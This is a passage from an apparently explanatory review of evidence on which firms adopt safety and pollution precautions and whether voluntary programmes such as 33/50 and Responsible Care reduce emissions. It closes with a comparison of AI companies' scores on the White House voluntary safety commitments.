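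Politicians can also get firms to cooperate by promising to drop the law only if every firm takes part. Joining then costs a firm $0.3 million but, if all the others have joined, lowers the chance of the law by the full 40 percentage points, which is worth $0.4 million to the firm.

Firms will do less to pre-empt a law that is less likely to pass. In Segerson and Miceli's model (1998), which Videras and Alberini summarise, the amount of pollution firms cut under a voluntary agreement depends directly on how likely legislation is. If the law in the example had only a 20% chance of passing, lowering that to 10% would be worth $1 million, so the industry would refuse to spend $3 million on it but might agree to something cheaper. If nobody was proposing a law, the industry would have no reason to spend anything on pre-empting one.

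Firms may also act early to bring about a law rather than prevent one. According to Lyon's article in *Regulation*, DuPont acted alone to encourage new rules that would raise its rivals' costs.

The 33/50 studies give little support to the prediction about concentrated industries. Innes and Sam found no significant effect of concentration on joining, and Arora and Cason found that firms in less concentrated industries were more likely to join. Arora and Cason explain that firms with many competitors use a clean record to win customers. The programme may also be a poor test of pre-emption, because companies joined individually and did not have to coordinate with competitors.

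### Metal finishers under threat

In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on waste water from American metal finishers, which coat and plate metal parts, and in 2001 it proposed stricter ones. Meanwhile, the agency and several trade associations set up the Strategic Goals Program, which ran from the end of 1997 to 2002. Members promised, among other things, to halve their water use and cut their releases of organic chemicals by 90%, both from 1992 levels. In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule, because it calculated that the rule would have closed half of the workshops doing this work for other firms.

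Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied 199 metal-finishing plants, 65 of which had joined. To measure how much the proposed rule threatened each plant, they calculated the share of its air emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. Among 166 plants with complete earlier records, a plant whose emissions all came from these chemicals was 17 to 20 percentage points more likely to join than a plant that emitted none of them. In the full sample, the estimate was 11 to 14 points and not statistically significant.

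Membership of the industry's main trade association made a bigger difference. Members were 33 to 38 percentage points more likely to join the programme than similar non-members. Brouhle and colleagues' figures imply that about 53% of members and 13% of other plants joined. This fits the theory that associations help firms act together, in an industry where 97% of businesses had only one plant. But the association had helped to design the programme and advertised it widely, so non-members may have known less about it.

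Innes and Sam's account fits less well here, because plants with more violations or larger penalties were no more likely to join. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that the owners may not have expected membership to affect how closely the EPA watched them. Plants were more likely to join in states with stricter environmental rules and in states where people gave more to environmental groups, which is some evidence that outside pressure mattered in other ways.

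The proposed rule may also have led plants that never joined to pollute less. Brouhle and colleagues found that plants whose emissions had shifted away from the chemicals threatened with regulation had made larger cuts overall, whether or not they were members. But part of this relationship is arithmetic. Suppose a plant emits 100 pounds a year, including 50 pounds of threatened chemicals, and closes a production line that emitted 30 of those 50. Its total falls to 70 pounds and the threatened share falls from 50% to 29%, even if the owner closed the line only because orders were down. The study had no data on changes in production, so it could not rule out this explanation.

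Ordinary inspection still seemed to matter. In three of the study's four analyses, plants that inspectors had visited more often just before the programme later reduced their emissions more. The association's members tended to make smaller reductions than other plants. An association may be able to get its members to join a programme but not to change how they run their plants.

### Action without a threat

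Even where regulation was weak, about a third of the large manufacturers in Videras and Alberini's sample joined each of two voluntary programmes, with 31% in Green Lights and 34% in WasteWi$e. In 33/50, where regulation was stronger, 56% took part. The programmes also differed in age, cost and subject, so the gap does not measure the effect of regulation.

Much of what these firms promised was cheap or profitable. Green Lights asked members to upgrade their lighting only where this would not hurt profits, and to choose options that returned at least 20% a year. By 1998 its 2,500 or so participants were saving more than $341 million a year on electricity. Many might have bought the new lights anyway as an ordinary investment. A third is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many large firms would accept a real cost without pressure from a regulator.

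Some firms make expensive promises even when they already comply with the rules. When the first figures on toxic releases came out, the chemical company Monsanto discovered that it was one of the country's largest polluters. It pledged to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992, although it was not violating any environmental standard. According to Arora and Cason, it was anticipating public pressure. But the figures existed only because Congress had made companies report them, so the government played a part even in this case.

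Governments can also raise participation by encouraging it. *What Determines the Decision to Implement EMAS?* (Bracke, Verbeke and Dejonckheere, 2008) tested this together with the effects of company finances, in the sample of 436 European companies described earlier. Companies with headquarters in countries that actively promoted the European Union's environmental management scheme were more likely to join it. Encouragement seemed to persuade more companies of the type that already tended to join, rather than attract a different type. Still, few of these large companies joined, although the estimated cost for firms with over 500 employees was only €85,000 to €322,000.

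The effect of a nearby regulator on safety also depends on who owns the company. In Gilje and Wittry's study of coal mines, violations rose after the inspectors' office moved further away, but only at mines owned by listed companies.

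## Do managers and safety staff make a difference?

Two organisations with the same size, ownership and regulation can still treat the same hazard differently because their managers disagree about how dangerous it is. The decision rule depends on Δp and L, and managers have to estimate both. The firm in the earlier example would turn down a $2 million precaution if its managers thought it lowered the risk of an accident by one percentage point, because they would expect to save only $1.5 million. If they thought it lowered the risk by two points, they would buy it, because they would expect to save $3 million. Specialist safety staff might correct such estimates and also know which precautions are worth buying.

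### Risk managers

Sadiq and Graham used the Memphis survey to test whether organisations with a risk manager take more precautions. About 44% of the organisations had one, defined as a full-time or part-time employee whose job is to design, adopt or carry out risk-management programmes. These organisations had taken 2.06 more of the survey's ten measures than organisations without one that were similar in size, sector, obstacles faced and concern about disasters. This is a large difference, since the average was 4.7 measures. Being four size bands larger, on a scale of eleven, was associated with about the same increase.

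The researchers also considered the opposite possibility, that an organisation might hire a risk manager to reassure its staff but give the manager no money and no access to senior executives. Such symbolic adoption could make things worse if everyone else stopped thinking about the danger. The researchers found no sign of this in the data. When the ten measures were examined one by one, organisations with a risk manager were more likely to have taken eight of them. *Organizational Risk Perception of Disasters*, Sadiq and Graham's earlier draft of the paper, reports that these organisations also scored higher on practical steps and on talk when the two were analysed separately.

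Part of the difference arises because the ten measures include routine parts of a risk manager's job, such as assessing the organisation's vulnerability, attending courses elsewhere and mentioning a possible disaster in a meeting. An organisation that appoints someone to do these things will score higher almost automatically, even if its building becomes no safer.

The gap may also depend on who completed the survey. Sadiq and Graham list 51 respondents as risk managers. If that is right, risk managers completed it for more than half of the 92 or so organisations that had one. They would remember precautions that an owner might forget, and few would want to admit to having done little. If each reported one more measure than the owner would have, this would account for about 0.55 of the 2.06. However, *Obstacles and Disaster Risk Reduction* (Sadiq and Weible, 2010) describes what appear to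 be the same 51 people simply as managers, so the number of risk managers could be lower.

A different error would make the gap look too small. Some organisations divide risk management among several departments, and the survey probably counted them as having no risk manager. If these organisations were well prepared, they raised the average of the group without a risk manager.

### Cause or sign of commitment

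Even if the gap were measured accurately, it would not show that risk managers cause organisations to take more precautions. The draft says that hiring one "leads to" more measures, but the published version claims only an association. The draft also explains that cause and effect could run the other way, because an organisation that already has many precautions has more reason to hire someone to look after them.

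Alternatively, committed leaders may both hire risk managers and pay for precautions. Suppose that half of all organisations have such leaders and take 6.5 measures on average, while the rest take 3. Suppose also that 80% of the committed organisations and 20% of the others hire a risk manager, and that risk managers have no effect on the number of measures taken. Organisations with a risk manager would then average 5.8 measures and those without one 3.7. This gap of 2.1 is almost exactly what Sadiq and Graham found.

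Their data suggest that differences between the organisations matter a good deal. The gap was roughly 3.8 measures before adjustment (calculated from the correlation they report), so nearly half of it disappears once the regression accounts for size, sector and the other features. The regression captured leaders' commitment only crudely, because it averaged lack of support from senior managers with five other obstacles. A better measure of commitment might remove much of the remaining gap.

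A customer comparing two suppliers, or an outsider comparing safety teams at AI developers, can treat safety staff as a sign of commitment even if the staff achieve nothing themselves. But a government that required every firm to appoint a risk manager would gain only the effect that risk managers themselves have. Appointing one would also no longer be a sign of commitment, because uncommitted firms would have to do it too.

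An experiment could measure the effect directly. Sadiq and Graham recommend in their draft that governments offer free risk-management services to organisations that can't afford their own. If more organisations applied than a government could serve, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the losers a few years later. The two groups would be about equally committed, so commitment could not explain a difference between them.

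### Worry and decision-makers

Managers' worry about disasters also predicts precautions, but only weakly. Respondents in Memphis rated how much each of 15 disasters, from bird flu to earthquakes, worried their organisation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sadiq and Graham added up the ratings. The average total was 457, and each extra point predicted 0.0017 more measures, so an organisation that worried ten points more about every disaster would be expected to have taken only about a quarter of a measure more. One standard deviation, or 285 points, predicted about half a measure more.

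Han and Nigg (2011), in *The Influences of Business and Decision Makers’ Characteristics on Disaster Preparedness*, found a similar pattern among the businesses in Santa Cruz County. They asked owners and other decision-makers how likely a damaging earthquake was within 1, 10 and 30 years, and how badly it would damage the business. They multiplied likelihood by severity to get a score from 0 to 27. Each additional point was associated with 0.08 to 0.11 more preparedness activities, out of a possible 17, so a score one standard deviation higher again corresponded to about half an activity more.

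Their comparison is somewhat better than the one in Memphis because it adjusts for how well prepared each firm was before the 1989 earthquake. This earlier preparedness was the strongest predictor. Each activity a firm had undertaken by 1989 was associated with about 0.66 more activities in 1997, partly because precautions last. A shelf braced in 1988 was probably still braced nine years later. Decision-makers also had to recall in 1997 what they had done before the earthquake, and those who were proud of their current preparations may have remembered more.

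The true effect of worry could be larger than either estimate. An owner who has strengthened her building should expect less damage from an earthquake, which lowers her score for perceived risk as her preparedness rises. The estimates could also be too high. Taking an earthquake course may make people more worried, and a firm in a fragile building has good reason both to worry and to prepare.

The owner's beliefs seemed to matter more than the owner's gender or race. Firms owned by women and firms owned by non-white people both reported slightly more activities, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 52 of the businesses had non-white owners, so the study could easily have missed a real difference by race.

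Larger firms had prepared more, but firms in better financial condition had prepared less. Han and Nigg mention overconfidence as a possible reason. If so, the overconfidence must be about something other than the risk of an earthquake, because the difference remained among firms whose decision-makers saw the same earthquake risk. For example, the owner of a thriving business may expect to be able to afford repairs.

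In his first analysis of the Memphis data, Sadiq found that a related attitude, concern about what a disaster would do to the organisation, mattered more. Respondents rated 13 possible impacts, such as loss of life or loss of customers, from 1 (minor) to 5 (major). Each extra point on the average rating raised the predicted latent score by 0.53. But this result depends on his decision to count missing answers as zero, which treated respondents who skipped the questions about both impacts and precautions as unconcerned and as having taken no precautions. A few such cases can create an apparent link between concern and action where none exists.

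When Sadiq dropped the incomplete cases, concern was no longer significant. It was also not significant in the later analysis with Graham, which included worry in the same regression. The evidence that managers' fears have a general effect therefore comes mainly from the two measures of perceived risk, and both suggest the effect is small.

### Obstacles that appear only when an organisation tries

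Managers may want to prepare and be unable to. The Memphis researchers asked respondents to rate six obstacles to disaster planning from 1 (minor) to 5 (major). The obstacles were lack of money, lack of support from senior managers, lack of support from other staff, two kinds of missing information, and unclear benefits. Sadiq averaged the six ratings and found that their relationship with precautions was curved. If x is the average rating, obstacles change the predicted latent score by

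1.03x − 0.33x²

The slope of this curve, 1.03 − 0.66x, is positive until x reaches 1.56 and negative after that. On this estimate, organisations with a few mild obstacles take more precautions than those with none, while those with serious obstacles take fewer.

To explain a similar oddity in the same survey, Sadiq and Weible propose that organisations notice some obstacles only when they try to take precautions. For example, a firm whose owner has never thought about earthquakes would have taken no precautions and would report no obstacles. A firm that strengthened its warehouse after arguing with its finance director about the cost would report a mild obstacle and several precautions. A firm whose senior managers rejected every proposal would report severe obstacles and almost no precautions. Across these three firms, the number of precautions would rise and then fall as obstacles became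 more severe.

This could well happen, but Sadiq's curve is poor evidence for it.

| Average obstacle rating | Change in predicted latent score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.70 |
| 1.56 | +0.80 |
| 3 | +0.12 |
| 5 | −3.10 |

Nearly all of the rise comes between 0 and 1, but the lowest rating a respondent could give was 1. Averages fell below 1 only because Sadiq counted blanks and "not applicable" as zero. Here, too, people who skipped questions about both obstacles and precautions would make the line rise at the low end. When Sadiq left out the incomplete cases, both terms in the formula changed sign and lost statistical significance. Sadiq and Graham later fitted a straight line instead and found that each extra point on the obstacle scale was associated with 0.37 fewer measures.

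Sadiq and Weible's separate analysis of each obstacle provides better evidence for the explanation. Organisations were 37% more likely to have strengthened a building if lack of support was a major obstacle than if it was a minor one, and 43% more likely to have sent someone to a disaster meeting or course elsewhere. Strengthening a building costs money and disrupts work, so attempting it would reveal opposition. Staff may also go to outside meetings because colleagues won't help them.

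Organisation size might instead explain why lack of support is associated with structural work, because these regressions did not adjust for size. The owner of a small shop has no senior managers who could refuse support, and she is also less likely to strengthen her building than a large organisation, which has more layers of management and more building projects. The association could therefore appear even if nobody had discovered an obstacle by trying to do the work.

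Lack of information was the obstacle most consistently associated with inaction. It predicted lower uptake of six of the ten measures, and organisations were 73% less likely to have held a workshop if it was a major obstacle than if it was a minor one. Sadiq and Weible recommend giving organisations more information about disasters. But organisations also gain information by assessing their vulnerability or holding a workshop, which Sadiq and Weible acknowledge could explain part of the result.

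Respondents rated lack of money as the worst obstacle on average, at 3.0, and lack of senior support as the mildest, at 2.0. The rating for senior support is hard to trust because about half the respondents were owners, presidents or chief executives, who are unlikely to name themselves as the reason their firm has no disaster plan. Junior employees whose proposals they had turned down might have answered differently, but the survey went to owners and risk managers.

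### Management style at pulp mills

Counting risk managers in a survey doesn't show how an organisation reached a decision. *Shades of Green* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2003) studied only 14 pulp mills, but in much more depth. The mills were in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Pulp mills turn wood into the raw material for paper and can heavily pollute rivers and air. Steadily tighter regulation had been crucial in making the mills cleaner, and many had gone well beyond what the law required. But some had improved more than others, and differences between the countries' rules did not necessarily explain why.

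The researchers attribute the remaining variation partly to each company's style of environmental management. Pressure from local communities and environmental activists also mattered, as did money. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2005), an article from the same project, describes how regulation and political pressure had made the mills more alike over three decades. Management style therefore explains differences within a range that regulation had already narrowed.

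Managers could not ignore costs either. In a working paper, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton write that there are limits to "just how unprofitable environmental measures can be". On this view, a committed manager may approve a filter that loses a little money, but not one that would put the mill out of business.

Fourteen mills are too few to separate these influences statistically. Regulation, community pressure, finances and management style, each strong or weak, would give 16 combinations, more than the number of mills. A correlation among 14 mills has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.15 among the 180 organisations in Sadiq and Graham's regression. The project's several publications don't add to the sample, since *Sources of Corporate Environmental Performance*, by Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, also uses 14 pulp mills in the same four countries.

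Management style is also harder to measure than the number of employees, because researchers have to judge it. A researcher who knows the mills' pollution records may interpret the same answers as commitment from the manager of a clean mill and as excuses from the manager of a dirty one. Style would then appear to explain performance when the researcher had partly inferred style from performance. One safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen the pollution figures classify the interviews.

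Researchers who study a few sites closely can learn things that the Memphis survey could not show, such as who first proposed a new filter, who opposed it, and whether the environmental manager arrived before or after the company bought it. The answers would help to show whether safety staff change decisions or merely carry out what senior managers had already decided. Researchers can also find employees who argue for safety without having it in their job title, whom a question about risk managers would miss.

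A separate study of the same industry, *Environmental Performance of Canadian Pulp and Paper Plants*, also found that management mattered. Plants performed better when senior managers were involved and when employees had received environmental education. Managers saw the government and the public as more important sources of pressure than investors and customers. The study relied on managers' own perceptions, and managers at clean plants have an obvious reason to credit good management. Even so, it supports the idea that safety staff need support from senior managers. The yes-or-no question in Memphis about having a risk manager could not measure that support.

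## Do firms that join voluntary schemes become safer?

Several of the features described so far predict membership of a scheme rather than safety itself. Companies with less short-term debt were more likely to join the European Union's environmental management scheme, and companies liable for old waste sites were more likely to join 33/50. These features also predict investment in safety if members go on to reduce hazards that they would otherwise have left alone, but if joining changes nothing, they predict only which firms will announce a commitment.

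### Telling selection from effect

Members may differ from non-members before they join, and this selection effect can bias comparisons between them in either direction. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that some firms may join because they are going to cut pollution anyway, which makes a scheme look better than it is. Others may join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want help, which makes the scheme look worse.

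Matching deals with part of the problem by comparing each member with a non-member of similar size, industry and past pollution. But, like regression, it can't account for differences that nobody has measured. For example, a new chief executive who wants cleaner plants may sign a pledge and replace the boilers in the same year. Researchers would then count the fall in pollution from the new boilers as an effect of the scheme.

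Records from before a scheme began can show whether its members were already improving faster than non-members. Suppose that members' emissions fall by 8% a year after the scheme begins and non-members' fall by 4%. If the two groups' emissions were already falling at those rates, the scheme did not cause the difference of four percentage points a year.

Researchers can also look for an instrument, which is something that changes a firm's chance of joining but affects its emissions in no other way. A lottery for invitations would be ideal. Suppose that 60% of invited firms join and 10% of the others do, and that emissions fall by three percentage points more among the invited firms. Then

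effect of joining = difference in emissions ÷ difference in joining = 3 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 6 points

The division is necessary because many invited firms never join, which shrinks the difference between the two groups. Regulators rarely invite firms by lottery, so researchers have to find situations that resemble one.

### What the 33/50 baseline counted

The EPA launched 33/50 in 1991 but measured its goals from 1988, so a company could count cuts it had already made. In the sample that Vidovic and Khanna describe in their supplement, the average joiner released 2.13 million pounds of the target chemicals in 1990, after earlier cuts of 0.66 million. If all those cuts came after 1988, the joiners as a group were already 24% below the baseline and needed to cut only another 12% from their 1990 level to meet the 33% goal for 1992. By 1990, the firms that stayed out had cut their releases by about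 12%.

The EPA announced that the country had reached the 33/50 programme's 50% goal in 1994, a year early. That total covered national releases, so it included cuts by firms that never joined and cuts made before the programme began. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, cites Vidovic and Khanna's (2007) finding that firms had made most of the reductions credited to 33/50 before it started. Coglianese and Nash take this as a sign that firms joined to claim credit for what they had already done.

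The evidence for that motive is mixed. In the supplement, firms with larger past cuts were more likely to join, but the link disappeared once Vidovic and Khanna accounted for which firms the EPA had invited first. In Innes and Sam's sample, the firms that stayed out had made proportionally larger cuts than those that joined. Whether or not the baseline attracted firms, it made the programme look more successful than it was.

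### Did 33/50 reduce emissions?

Some early estimates were favourable. Khanna and Damon estimated that membership reduced chemical companies' releases by about 28% in the first three years. But their figure included two ozone-damaging chemicals that firms had to phase out anyway. When Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left these out, the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared.

*How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work?* (Sam, Innes and Khanna, 2006) summarises her results by industry. Membership reduced releases of the other 15 chemicals at paper and fabricated-metal plants, increased them at chemical and primary-metal plants, and had no clear effect in four other industries.

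Sam and colleagues also examined how joining might have reduced pollution, using a sample of 107 large manufacturers that had answered a survey about their environmental management. Firms that joined 33/50 were more likely to adopt a system that treats pollution as a defect to be reduced continuously, and firms with this system released less of the target chemicals. Joining also seemed to reduce releases directly, during the programme and afterwards. Joining may therefore have reduced pollution partly by leading firms to adopt the system, but the survey recorded which firms had it in 1994, so some may have adopted it before they joined.

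The later paper *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared plants that had made a commitment with plants that had not, using 2,034 plants belonging to 197 member companies. The EPA recognised a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so a plant gained little publicity of its own by committing. Emissions fell over the period, but Vidovic and Khanna found no evidence that a plant's commitment contributed to the fall.

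This result is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. In one version of the analysis, committed plants emitted about 10% less, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 63% less to 120% more (calculated from the coefficient and standard error in the supplement). The data are therefore consistent with either a large cut or a large increase in pollution. The comparison also misses any effect that membership had across all of a company's plants. If a chief executive signed the pledge and then told every plant manager to cut emissions, committed and uncommitted plants would improve together.

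Bi and Khanna (2012) also used the records of individual plants, but included plants whose parent companies had never joined. They found that participation was associated with a significant fall in releases. When Vidovic and Khanna followed this approach but weighted releases by toxicity, they again found no significant effect. The choice of comparison group therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

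### What the plants did differently

A plant can lower its emissions by producing less waste or by dealing with the waste afterwards. The engineering company Eaton, for example, joined 33/50 and set out to replace a toxic solvent that it used to clean metal parts. A plant that keeps using the solvent can recycle it, burn it for energy or treat it by destroying or stabilising it. The EPA preferred firms to reduce waste at source and ranked treatment last, but it gave equal credit for every method.

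*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) studied these choices at about 12,000 plants. The instrument for membership was whether the parent company was among the first 600 that the EPA invited. The table shows the estimated effect of membership, in percentage points, on the chance that a plant used each method on the target chemicals.

| Method | 1991–95 | 1996–2004 | 2005–13 |
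|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing waste at source | +9 | −5 | Not significant |
| Recycling | +13 | +8 | +20 |
| Burning for energy | +10 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Treatment | +35 | +31 | +24 |

Use of the EPA's least favoured method increased by far the most. McGuire and colleagues also found that, during the programme, treatment of chemicals that 33/50 did not cover was 31 points higher. They take the results as evidence that a temporary scheme can have lasting effects and that its lessons spread to other chemicals.

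But the plants that joined may already have differed from the others. The first 600 companies were the biggest polluters, which are likely to own treatment equipment already. McGuire and colleagues adjusted for the parent company's emissions in 1990, but they had no records of what plants did before 1991, so they could not compare earlier trends. The gap in treatment also covers other chemicals and is still there up to 18 years after the programme ended, so it looks a lot like a permanent difference between plants. The increase in waste reduction at source, the smallest of the four increases, is more convincing as an effect of joining because it appeared during the programme and disappeared afterwards.

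### Responsible Care

Unlike 33/50, which had a numerical goal, the chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care, set no level of emissions. It asked members to follow more than 100 management practices, and King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a firm could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the trade association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

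Responsible Care could still have worked through peer pressure, because executives of lagging firms might feel embarrassed at the association's meetings. Members could also learn from one another there. But a firm could use its membership to hide how little it had done. It would share the industry's improved reputation, and outsiders would find it harder to tell which members had done the work.

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with federal pollution records for 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and then calculated

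relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and sector

By this measure, members were dirtier than other firms in the same sectors when the programme began. They were also larger and better known, judging by whether business students recognised their names or brands.

King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In the analysis that didn't correct for selection, members improved more slowly. When they adjusted for permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that this second result is weak evidence, because few firms joined or left during the period. They also distrust the output figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output had fallen to 80% of the previous year's might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or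 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used employment records for 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% at the others. A simple comparison of these trends would be misleading, because members started with more pollution per employee and so had more to cut.

The researchers' instruments included the features of a company's other plants. If neighbours in New Jersey put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant and Dow joins Responsible Care as a result, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member's plant, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If pollution then falls there, membership is a likely reason. This reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and also installs it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests and found no sign of such a problem, but they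 acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid. Another instrument was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since such a firm had joined for other reasons.

Without the instruments, membership was associated with about 20% more pollution per employee, even after adjustment for the plant's earlier pollution. With them, the estimate fell to 3–5% and was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent harm came from the kind of firm that joined. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of membership ran from 2% less pollution to 12% more, so any average benefit was probably very small. This is much stronger evidence than the 33/50 result from Vidovic and Khanna, whose interval was too wide to rule out much. The finding is consistent with symbolic adoption, but firms may instead have followed the management codes faithfully without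 polluting less.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that membership significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of members' plants. It had the least effect at cleaner plants, while some of the dirtier ones may have cut their pollution a little.

Responsible Care's codes cover emergency planning and preventing plant accidents as well as emissions. King and Lenox left out accidents and emergency planning because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm. Neither study can therefore show whether members became less likely to have a disaster like Bhopal.

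### Outside audits

Responsible Care later changed its rules. Responding to Lenox's criticism, an industry spokesman said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data end in 2001, before Responsible Care required outside certification, so their findings apply only to the version in which firms assessed themselves. Certification makes it harder to claim practices that don't exist, but an auditor who checks only that a company has a management system could still pass a plant whose emissions hadn't fallen.

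ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. To gain a certificate, a plant must identify its effects on the environment, set goals, check its progress and correct any shortfalls. An outside auditor verifies that this management system exists, but the standard doesn't limit the plant's emissions. The firms that adopt it tend to be larger polluters that sell directly to consumers, so the selection problem arises here too.

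The results for these management systems are slightly better than for Responsible Care. A study by Potoski and Prakash, which Coglianese and Nash regard as one of the most sophisticated, found that certified plants spent less time in breach of environmental rules, but only one week less on average. This measures compliance rather than voluntary investment. The plants' toxic releases also fell somewhat, though Potoski and Prakash called this "not a very large improvement". Darnall and Kim found that firms with such systems reported better environmental performance, but this was based on the firms' own assessments.

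Even a scheme with audits can be hard to judge, as Mexico's Clean Industry Program shows. Firms hired outside auditors to find breaches of environmental law, agreed a plan to correct them, and then received a certificate and two years without inspections. The programme attracted larger and dirtier plants that had already been fined. After the two years, members and non-members were equally likely to be fined. This was an improvement if members would otherwise have kept breaking the law more often than non-members, but the programme may have done nothing if their earlier fines were partly bad luck.

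Voluntary schemes with weak checks have recognised firms that did not deserve it. Performance Track, once the EPA's main voluntary programme, gave public recognition and lighter regulation to plants that it presented as environmental leaders. The agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector, and that many did not keep their commitments. The US Department of Energy ran a greenhouse gas register that let firms choose which reductions to report. Kim and Lyon found that participants' emissions rose while they were reporting cuts.

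### Regulation and community pressure

Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes have small effects where they have any. A programme's total effect also depends on how many firms join:

total effect = number of members × average effect per member

Strict conditions may increase how much each member improves, but they usually mean that fewer firms join. If all plants emitted the same amount, a scheme that cut emissions by 20% at 1% of plants would reduce the total by 0.2%, while one that cut them by 2% at 20% of plants would reduce it by 0.4%. At its peak in 2008, Performance Track had about 575 members, out of hundreds of thousands of plants that could have applied. 33/50 attracted a much larger share of the firms it invited because it was easy to join, and an attempt to continue it with stricter conditions failed.

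Programmes seem to do more when regulators or local communities put pressure on firms. The EPA had announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals before it launched 33/50, and Maxwell and colleagues found larger cuts in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. By contrast, the effect of Climate Wise, an EPA programme on greenhouse gases, lasted no more than a year or two. Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the programme's weak incentives.

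Experience in Latin America also suggests that voluntary agreements work better where regulators are strong. Chile negotiated agreements with clear targets, deadlines and penalties, and researchers credit their success partly to its relatively strong environmental regulator. Mexican officials tried a voluntary programme for tanneries because they couldn't enforce the existing rules. The programme failed too, because the same weak institutions left the tanneries with little reason to keep their promises.

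These comparisons don't show what share of the total improvement comes from the schemes, since a threat of regulation can also lead firms to act without joining one. Suppose a proposed law leads every firm in an industry to cut its emissions by 20%, and members of a voluntary scheme cut theirs by another two percentage points. A comparison of members with non-members would correctly credit the scheme with two points but miss the 20 that came from the threat. An observer who looked only at members would see a 22% cut and might credit all of it to the scheme.

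## Which AI developers do more on safety, and what do they have in common?

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Like the members of 33/50, these companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises. They differ widely in size, ownership and business, so comparing their records is a first test of whether the features that predict safety measures in other industries also predict them among AI developers.

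### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them. One indicator was whether a company had let outsiders attack its models to look for dangerous behaviour (external red-teaming). A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Leaks and press reports did not count.

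| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Signed | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 24 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 23 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 22 | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 16 | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 13 | September 2023 | No |
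| Inflection | 11 | July 2023 | No |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 4 | July 2024 | No |

The scores range from 83.3% for OpenAI to 13.3% for Apple. The published paper gives the average as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its text, while a longer version gives 53%. The published paper also lists Adobe's score as 36.7%, or 11 indicators, but its averages are correct only if Adobe met 15. The table and calculations below use 15 for Adobe and 53.3% for the average.

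Two researchers scored each company separately and then settled their differences with the rest of the team. They had initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, about seven per company, mostly because the commitments were vague. Differences in interpretation could therefore explain OpenAI's lead of one indicator over Anthropic, but not its lead of 21 over Apple.

### Forum members and early signatories

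OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

These two gaps are almost the same finding, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection, a start-up. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average. It is only one company, but its score gives no reason to think that signing early mattered in itself.

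Forum members scored higher partly because one indicator was belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most of the seven companies that met it did so through the Forum. But members met about ten more indicators than non-members on average (22.3 against 12.2), so that one indicator explains only a small part of the gap.

The Forum may also help its members keep their promises, since it publishes technical reports on how to do so. Its founders averaged 78.3%, while Amazon and Meta, which had been members for less than eight months when evidence collection ended, each scored 66.7%. The founders may have scored higher because membership helped them, or because the companies keenest on safety founded the Forum. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they could not check whether members were already ahead before they joined. When King and Lenox followed chemical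 firms over time, they found no clear benefit from joining Responsible Care.

Many non-members also had less safety work to do. One commitment covers the security of model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is a poor fit for companies that develop few models of their own.

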